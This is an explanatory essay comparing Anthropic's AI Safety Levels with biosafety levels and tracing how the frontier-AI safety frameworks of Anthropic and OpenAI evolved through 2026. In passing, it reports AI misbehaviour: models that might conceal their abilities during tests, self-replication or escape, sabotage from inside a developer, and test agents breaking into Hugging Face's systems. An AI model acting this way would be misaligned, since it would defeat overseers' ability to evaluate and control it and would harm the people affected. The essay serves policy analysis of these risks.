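If Anthropic had raised its security to the ASL-3 standard in the autumn of 2023, Claude 2 would still have been an ASL-2 model. Better safety training wouldn't have changed a model's level either, because Anthropic intended ASL-3 to describe a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the model would refuse to use them. It reasoned that a thief could remove the refusals with a little more training, for less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

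The decision test also gives different results for safeguards and models. Anthropic's managers could order ASL-3 security for a chess program, but they couldn't make the program an ASL-3 model by ordering it.

Anthropic's policy set out in writing when to correct the assessment of a model and when to improve its safeguards. If a model set off a warning test before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it would write a new one, and the model would stay at its old level. If it found that the model really was close to the next level, training would have to wait for better safeguards.

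By these tests, the first version was a combined scale. Anthropic had no other number for a model's abilities, so "ASL-3 model" served as an official rating, even if the footnote shows it was meant only as shorthand, like "BSL-4 virus". Biologists who want to rate a virus can use its risk group.

### What the two systems share

The table compares the first ASLs with biosafety levels as American laboratories use them.

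| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 defined, 4 sketched, more expected |
| Measures | Each level adds to the one below | The same |
| Summary table | Microbes come straight after the level number | Dangerous abilities come straight after the level number |
| What containment is for | Keeping microbes away from people | Keeping weights away from thieves, and models from escaping |
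| Rating for the danger alone | Risk group | None |
| What determines the level | The microbe and the work | The model's abilities |
| Release to the public | Not covered | Deployment measures |
| Authors | CDC and NIH, with more than 200 contributors | One company, with outside advice |

The count of contributors comes from *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, which summarizes the US biosafety manual for readers who work on AI policy.

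Like the standard biosafety tables, Anthropic's summary lets a reader match precautions to the danger without considering how people will use the model.

Anthropic changed the meaning of "containment" when it borrowed the term from biosafety. In a laboratory, containment mainly means preventing accidents, such as a worker breathing in a droplet. Anthropic used the word for risks that come from merely possessing a model, and its ASL-3 measures were mostly about theft. According to *Biosafety and biosecurity approaches to restrain/contain and counter SARS-CoV-2/COVID-19 pandemic*, biosafety is about unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity covers loss, theft, misuse and intentional release. Much of what Anthropic called containment was therefore closer to biosecurity. But the two overlap, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* notes that tracking dangerous materials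 and controlling access to them also makes accidents less likely.

### What Anthropic left out

A biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, but under the 2023 policy a model had one level however people used it. An ASL-3 model would have been ASL-3 whether Anthropic gave access to twenty approved vaccine researchers or to twenty million users.

The measures within a level did depend partly on the activity. Anthropic distinguished storing a model from using it, and required experts to try to break the safeguards on each way of offering it. For example, letting customers retrain a model is riskier than letting them chat with it, and Anthropic admitted that a model might never pass this testing if outsiders could retrain it freely or download its weights. It also allowed for "tiered access", in which a small group of vetted researchers might use abilities that the public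 couldn't. The level number doesn't reflect these differences, so two ASL-3 models could have had quite different safeguards.

Some work in American laboratories also needs approval from a committee that reviews individual projects. NIH's rules on genetic engineering require institutions that receive its money for such research to have a biosafety committee of at least five people. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution.

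Anthropic's policy provided for several kinds of review, but none quite like that. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Amodei described to the summit as an external panel of experts with no financial stake in the company. Both bodies would receive the test results and a quarterly report from a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, listing any shortcomings. Outside experts also advised on the tests, including ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

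If a model set off a warning and Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, the board had to approve a new test before training could continue, because changing the test changed the policy. But the trust only had to be consulted, and no outsider had to agree before the company released a particular model. Anthropic mentioned external audits only in its rough sketch of ASL-4, because such a model could harm people outside the company.

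A biosafety committee doesn't guarantee safety either, since most of its members may work for the institution that wants to do the experiment. But a neighbour of the laboratory can ask questions before the work starts.

### Levels for models that nobody had built

Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with biosafety levels is imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels are for microbes that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for models nobody had built. It compared writing the levels to "building the airplane while flying it". It planned to define each level just before it was needed, so ASL-4 would be defined before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model.

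This left the scale without an upper limit. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) argues that open-ended levels make it harder to judge catastrophic risks reliably. That seems a fair criticism of a scale that people use to compare dangers, but an artificial limit would hardly be better. INES stops at 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating.

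Another part of biosafety's history, NIH's levels P1 to P4, would have been a better precedent for Anthropic than the one it used. These levels were for microbes with recombinant DNA, many of which nobody had yet made, and NIH revised its rules as scientists learned more.

Biologists tend to start with strict containment when a hazard is unknown, as they do with close relatives of BSL-4 microbes. Vaniver notes that samples from other planets would also count as BSL-4 by default. Anthropic instead treated a model as ASL-2 until a test showed otherwise. Vaniver objected that the test might reveal the danger too late, because a company with only ASL-2 security would already have a dangerous model on its computers. News that the company had paused might even attract thieves.

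Another commentator replied that Anthropic had built in a safety margin. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The warning was meant to go off when a model was still a sixfold increase short of real danger. Suppose danger starts at 600 units, so the warning threshold is 100. In the worst case, a model is tested at 99 units and just misses the threshold. The next test, at 396 units, sets off the warning while the model is still well short of 600.

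The calculation is valid only if the company can judge how far a model is from being dangerous, and abilities may not grow smoothly with computing power. Vaniver accepted that the margin helped, but still thought it safer for a model to cross the danger threshold inside a company that already had ASL-3 security.

### Products, copies and users

A BSL-4 laboratory aims to let nothing out, but Anthropic makes money by letting the public use the models it contains. Anthropic's announcement compared the policy to the testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale, which is a better comparison for the commercial release of models. Biology also treats containment and public release as separate questions. When a company wants to sell a live vaccine, a medicines regulator decides whether the weakened microbe is safe to give to people, and the biosafety level of the laboratory that made it doesn't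 settle that.

Anthropic responded by adding deployment measures, which biosafety levels lack. It could also argue that customers don't receive the model itself. They send it questions over the internet and get answers back, much as a hospital laboratory sends out test results and keeps the cultures. But the answers can be dangerous if they explain how to make a weapon.

Stealing model weights also differs from stealing microbes. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and the thief can run the copy on many computers or pass it on. A stolen vial of microbes could also grow into a large culture within days, but somebody has to carry the vial out of the building, while a thief on another continent can copy weights over a network. That is a reason to grade security by who might attack, as Anthropic did, rather than by how an accident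 might happen.

The danger of a model also depends on who is using it, whereas a virus infects careful and malicious people in the same way. The same virology lesson may help one person pass an exam and another make a weapon. Amodei gave the CFR audience the example of somebody who says they need to make a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, for a class at Stanford, and the model has to assess whether that is true.

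Biologists have also had to deal with malicious people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Airlocks and ventilation do not protect against someone who is allowed in, and American rules now require background checks for people who work with anthrax. Those rules are separate from the biosafety levels, whereas Anthropic included user vetting, misuse detection and protection against theft in its AI Safety Levels.

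Biology offers no help with models that might hide their abilities during a test. A microbe can't tell that somebody is testing it, but Anthropic warned that an ASL-4 model might be aware enough to do so and conceal what it can do. The model's own behavior would then make its hazard rating wrong. In 2023 Anthropic had only a preliminary answer, which was that testers should consider whether a model could undermine the test.

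### What people with laboratory experience have said

Few biosafety specialists seem to have commented publicly on the analogy. A commenter on Vaniver's post who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories called it "a good metaphor". The commenter was more worried that the commitments were voluntary and might let politicians appear to have acted, and wanted risk management professionals to have more say.

David Manheim, a policy researcher, is more critical in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He argues that microbes attack bodies, which change little and which scientists understand increasingly well, while AI could also do harm through computer systems, markets and governments. He adds that laboratory workers tend to accept safety rules because the rules protect them. The summary of the US biosafety manual, written for AI policy, makes the same point. The theft of a model doesn't make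 AI researchers ill, so the summary suggests that rules for AI may need to be legally binding.

A commenter on Manheim's post replied that whether an analogy is good depends on the point it's used to make. That is a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did. The differences Manheim lists are strong reasons not to copy laboratory precautions, but Anthropic mostly didn't copy them. The differences are weaker reasons not to use numbered sets of measures that get stricter as the danger grows.

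Anyone borrowing from biosafety standards might also copy their faults. *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* finds that the standards often rely on lists, which go out of date and ignore context, and that poor reporting makes it hard to tell how well they work. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a 2026 proposal for biology laboratories that run on automated equipment, moves closer to Anthropic's approach. According to the proposal, existing American rules focus on the microbes a laboratory knowingly handles, but a hacker who took control of a robotic laboratory that works only with harmless microbes could still use it to make a dangerous one. The proposal therefore sorts laboratories into tiers by what they could do in the wrong hands, and attaches security measures to each tier.

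## How the meaning of AI Safety Levels changed from 2023 to 2026

In Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, "ASL-3" could describe either a dangerous model or the precautions around it. Anthropic separated the two meanings thirteen months later and has revised the policy several times since. An ASL number now refers only to safeguards, and since February 2026 only to those Anthropic already has in place.

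| Version | In force from | What an ASL number belongs to | How Anthropic describes a model's danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A model, a set of safeguards, or both | By the same number |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A set of safeguards | By capability thresholds |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | A set of safeguards | By four thresholds with numbers of their own |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | Safeguards on existing models | By four thresholds without numbers |

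### October 2024: the number moves to the safeguards

In its changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic explains that "ASL" now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards, whereas it "previously also referred to models". The company began to describe the danger with capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon.

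This gave Anthropic roughly the same distinction that biologists make. The threshold, like a risk group, describes the hazard, and the ASL, like a biosafety level, describes the protection. But a threshold is cruder than a risk group, because a model has either reached it or not.

Anthropic made the change because it wanted to match safeguards to particular abilities rather than to broad categories of model. This also let it change its mind about one ability without redefining a whole category. In 2023, a model counted as ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running. By October 2024, Anthropic thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards but doesn't require those safeguards.

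Version 2.0 also reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 a model stayed at ASL-2 until it passed a test Anthropic had chosen in advance. From October 2024 Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This partly answers Vaniver's complaint that the company treated models as safe by default, though Anthropic still assessed its own models.

The same revision removed the sixfold safety margin between the warning test and real danger, which one commentator had used to defend the 2023 policy. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. It replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much further training would improve a model. Full tests also became less frequent, due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of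 other improvements rather than three.

Finally, the ASL-3 measures for using a model began to depend on who uses it. Before Anthropic offers a model to the general public, experts must try hard to break its safeguards. For its own staff and trusted customers, Anthropic may rely on access controls and monitoring instead. This change made the levels a little more like biosafety levels, which depend on the procedure as well as the microbe.

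### March 2025: thresholds get numbers too

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) lists four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use these weapons | ASL-3 for deployment and security |
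| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources | Probably ASL-4 for both, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 for security, and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 for security, and probably a written case |

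A capability threshold and the safeguards it requires don't always have the same number. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, so a person who heard that a model was "at level 4 for AI research" might wrongly expect ASL-4 safeguards. Risk groups and biosafety levels cause the same confusion.

A model can also now have different levels for security and deployment. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher but couldn't help with weapons, Anthropic would have to protect its weights under the ASL-3 security standard but could release it under the ASL-2 deployment standard. The label "ASL-3" alone wouldn't show whether the model met the ASL-3 standard for security or for deployment.

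Anthropic explained in its changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, one model might be excellent at biology and poor at AI research, while another has the opposite strengths. A single scale has to rank one above the other or call them equal, and there is no obvious way to choose. For the same reason, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it had built a model at the current one, and instead promised to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

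The entry on this change still used the term "ASL-N models" in the July 2026 edition, five months after Anthropic officially stopped using the levels for models.

### How Anthropic measured the danger in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the weapons and research thresholds more precisely. For CBRN-3, testers compare what a person could do with full access to the model to what the same person could do using the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attacker has money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. Vaniver had suggested this kind of fixed baseline, which prevents a model from dropping below the threshold just because dangerous information has spread.

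For AI R&D-5, Anthropic put a number on "dramatic acceleration". It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train the leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after the main training run were worth about threefold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 = about 35

A normal year therefore multiplied "effective compute" by 35. Two years of progress in one year would multiply it by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded down to 1,000. Either an observed or a projected increase of that size would meet the threshold.

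Version 2.2 also allows protection to fall while a model remains equally dangerous. If another company passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk from AI had become. On the 2023 scale, lowering a model's number would have made the model look less dangerous.

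### May 2025: a narrower ASL-3

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Its only substantive change was to a footnote on which thieves the ASL-3 security standard must stop. Anthropic had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees under the control of a foreign government, from the standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider is an employee who has access to the systems that process a model's weights, or can request temporary access.

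The standard still covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, other employees and government hackers who use untargeted methods, but it had never covered a state that singled out Anthropic.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. The danger at AI R&D-4 comes mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

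The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but Anthropic also argued that employees hardly affect the risk because few of them could steal a model. One theft might be enough, since an employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic would have to believe that an employee is very unlikely to do this, and it may well be right.

Eight days later, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time, so it had narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. Anyone who had learned in April what ASL-3 protected against would have overestimated that protection by the end of May. New Zealand's ministers similarly changed the rules of a Covid alert level but kept its number.

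### ASL-3 without a finding of danger

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, applying the ASL-3 standards to Opus 4 and keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, although it had not concluded that the model could do so.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". That meant applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic had predicted in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule this out.

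A household that finds an unlabelled bottle under the sink might lock it away with the drain cleaner. The bottle has no hazard rating yet, because nobody has decided that it contains lye, but it already has the same protection as a grade 3 bottle.

The arithmetic of such a decision doesn't require certainty. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has passed the threshold. If it has, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would add a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is:

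0.2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2 deaths a year

Safeguards that stop 90% of such attacks would save an average of 1.8 of those lives a year. The company could reasonably decide that this is worth the cost, but it could not truthfully announce that the model had passed the threshold.

Under the 2023 definitions, Anthropic would have had to call Opus 4 an "ASL-3 model" to apply the same safeguards, and so claim a danger that nobody had established. Some people still interpreted the decision about safeguards as a rating of the model. The news site Axios reported that Anthropic had classified it as level 3 on a four-point scale, although the scale had no fixed top.

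Anthropic first applied its safeguards against helping people make known weapons at least sixteen months before it judged that its models could meaningfully give that help. In February 2026 it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". By September 2026 it had judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

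Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to take precautions. But because it acted early, it could only say that it couldn't rule out having reached one, which is less persuasive than saying it had. Anthropic acknowledged that this uncertainty made its public case weak.

The same pattern appeared with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what the threshold would have required.

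### February 2026: arguments for safety instead of higher levels

Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the scale with a three-column table. The left column describes a threshold, the middle column lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself, and the right column lists what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table below is abridged from the July 2026 text.

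| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its "ASL-3 protections" | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument, but covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
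| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Regular reports on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | Strong arguments that cover attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

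Only two cells of the table still contain an ASL number, both in the middle column. Anthropic's summary of its "ASL-3 protections" includes classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used, vetted access for trusted customers who need fewer restrictions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and various security controls. The details may change as long as the measures stay at least as strong. So "ASL-3" now refers to a minimum level of protection that Anthropic set in the past.

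The ASL-3 label also covers two different dangers. In 2025 Anthropic expected models that could substantially help a state weapons programme to need ASL-4. In 2026 it planned to handle the corresponding category with protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3. It recommended stricter security for the industry, roughly in line with SL4, the second highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

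In Appendix B of the policy, Anthropic explains that it stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers or failures the argument must cover.

A fixed list might require two people to approve every request to copy a model's weights. Under a policy that asks for an argument instead, a developer might claim that no criminal group could steal the weights, and cite that rule, the results of practice attacks and the number of staff with access as evidence. The developer could then adopt a better safeguard without waiting for the policy to be revised, but a list is easier to check. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

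### A separate scale for the risk that remains

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the reports assess what Anthropic calls "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Anthropic therefore describes the hazard with thresholds, its existing protection with ASLs, and the remaining risk with words such as "very low" and "low".

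These risk ratings can change when a safeguard turns out to be weaker than people thought. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report's security findings, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result, though it did not rise above "low". The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". People who knew only that the models had ASL-3 protections would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

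A verbal rating depends heavily on the reasoning behind it. METR, the research nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, reviewed the part of the February 2026 report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low" (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Moving the thresholds

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued four smaller revisions. None brought back higher ASLs, but together they redefined two of the thresholds.

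Until May 2026, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team. Since then it has covered models that can stand in for scarce human experts, of whom there might be hundreds in the world. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19. The planned safeguards stayed the same when the threshold changed.

The threshold for automated research proved harder to define. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers could take that to mean either twice as much progress or twice as productive researchers, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. In April Anthropic said it meant twice as much progress.

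Under the July version, Anthropic can reach the threshold in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained without such help.
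- It is plausible that automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

In the July revision, Anthropic also settled a case that had troubled people in the discussion, in which AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but research has become so much harder that the overall pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, since the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch when AI progress starts to feed on itself, which Anthropic admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

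### November 2026: a threshold met without a new level

Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, Anthropic warned investors about the speed of its research, then amended the warning twice in just over two weeks. Zinner (2026) compared the versions of the warning in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

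| Date | Document | Position on the automated research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | AI has sped up progress, by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | No current model exceeds the threshold |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed it |
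| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

The last two entries are consistent because the system card concerns one model, while the prospectus includes a forecast. Anthropic did not think the model in the system card was close to replacing its researchers. In the prospectus, it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's policy counts such a forecast as meeting the threshold.

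Counting forecasts makes sense because much of the evidence about the pace of research arrives late. By the time a new model scores well on a test, the research that produced it is over. The American emergency classes for nuclear reactors cover expected damage for a similar reason. In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

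But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. A METR team spent eleven weeks on the question and disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

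### How close was the call?

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

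The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, the low end would mean about an 11-fold gain (9 to the power 1.1) and the high end about 585-fold (9 to the power 2.9). The threshold, 81-fold, is between them. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work could be different. Short accounts tend to omit these limits. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary with the finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

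The August figures were close to the threshold. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In the ninefold example, 1.97 gives about a 76-fold gain and 2 gives 81-fold. Nobody could detect the difference in danger between those gains, but only an acceleration of 2 meets the threshold.

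Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved in the assessment leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its published findings that the company had. She made the argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) in November, four days before Anthropic announced its determination.

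### What followed from crossing it

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning. But the "low" rating applies to the models of 15 July. Anthropic's determination came almost four months later and rests on models it hadn't yet built, so the earlier rating doesn't cover them.

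No ASL changed with the 10 November announcement, and Anthropic's models kept their ASL-3 protections. Under the May 2025 policy, progress at twice the normal rate would have called for at least ASL-4 security, although that policy measured the rate against a different baseline. Under version 3.4, that rate calls for the measures in the middle column of the table, none of which has a level number.

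Anthropic had already launched the ambitious security projects it had planned by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it completed an automated system for discovering jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. As with ASL-3 in 2025, Anthropic put some of the protections in place before the finding.

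The policy is less clear about what else the determination triggers. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold as a company, but a day earlier it said that its newest released model had not. Read literally, the rule might therefore not apply until Anthropic names a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors depends on the same definition, because it applies once the company has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model.

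Anthropic said in the amended prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

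## How other AI frameworks divide capability, safeguards and remaining risk

Anthropic's first policy used one number for both a model and its safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, published three months later in December 2023, graded each danger before and after safeguards. Most developers have since settled on a simpler approach, the capability threshold, which Anthropic has also used since October 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first. The companies differ in what reaching a threshold triggers and in whether they grade the remaining risk.

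### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. For each danger, OpenAI graded a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once with them ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation scores were all medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower. A pre-mitigation score of high or critical called for tighter security, since a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards.

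The table applies these rules to four hypothetical models.

| Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards | May OpenAI release it? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| B | Critical | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| C | High | High | No | Yes |
| D | Critical | Critical | No | No |

The pre-mitigation score was a hazard rating, and the post-mitigation score rated the remaining risk. Anyone who saw both scores could tell how much OpenAI was relying on its safeguards. OpenAI could release both A and B, but if somebody got around the safeguards, A would be no more dangerous than before, while B would be critical.

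The post-mitigation score was awkward to assign because OpenAI defined the grades mostly by what a model could do. Suppose a model can explain how to make a new weapon but refuses 99 out of 100 requests for the method. It still has the ability, so it doesn't fit the description of the medium grade, but it is much less dangerous than a model that always answers.

### High and Critical since April 2025

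The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the post-mitigation score and the two lower grades. High and Critical are now thresholds for what a model can do. High abilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical abilities create a new kind of route to such harm. The table shortens OpenAI's definitions.

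| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or makes a weapon with laboratory equipment and no human help | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company |
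| AI self-improvement | Is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Security controls |

The same grade requires different precautions in different categories, so describing a model as "High" is incomplete without the category. Thresholds aren't interchangeable between companies either. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of progress, though from a different baseline.

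If a capability reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework has an appendix of safeguards for the High standard, but as of April 2025 OpenAI had not written one for Critical.

OpenAI now judges safeguards separately from abilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Judging safeguards separately avoids describing a model's refusal as a loss of ability. But the public learns only that the safeguards passed, whereas a post-mitigation score would have put the remaining risk in one of four grades.

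Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

### Which framework applies now

The Critical threshold was hypothetical until 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra wasn't involved.

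In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, saying it needed an approach that went beyond the current one.

OpenAI added precautions before it had a firm rating for Astra. Once it thought the model might be Critical, it required its strictest security for all work on it and began to monitor every use of it that involved tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

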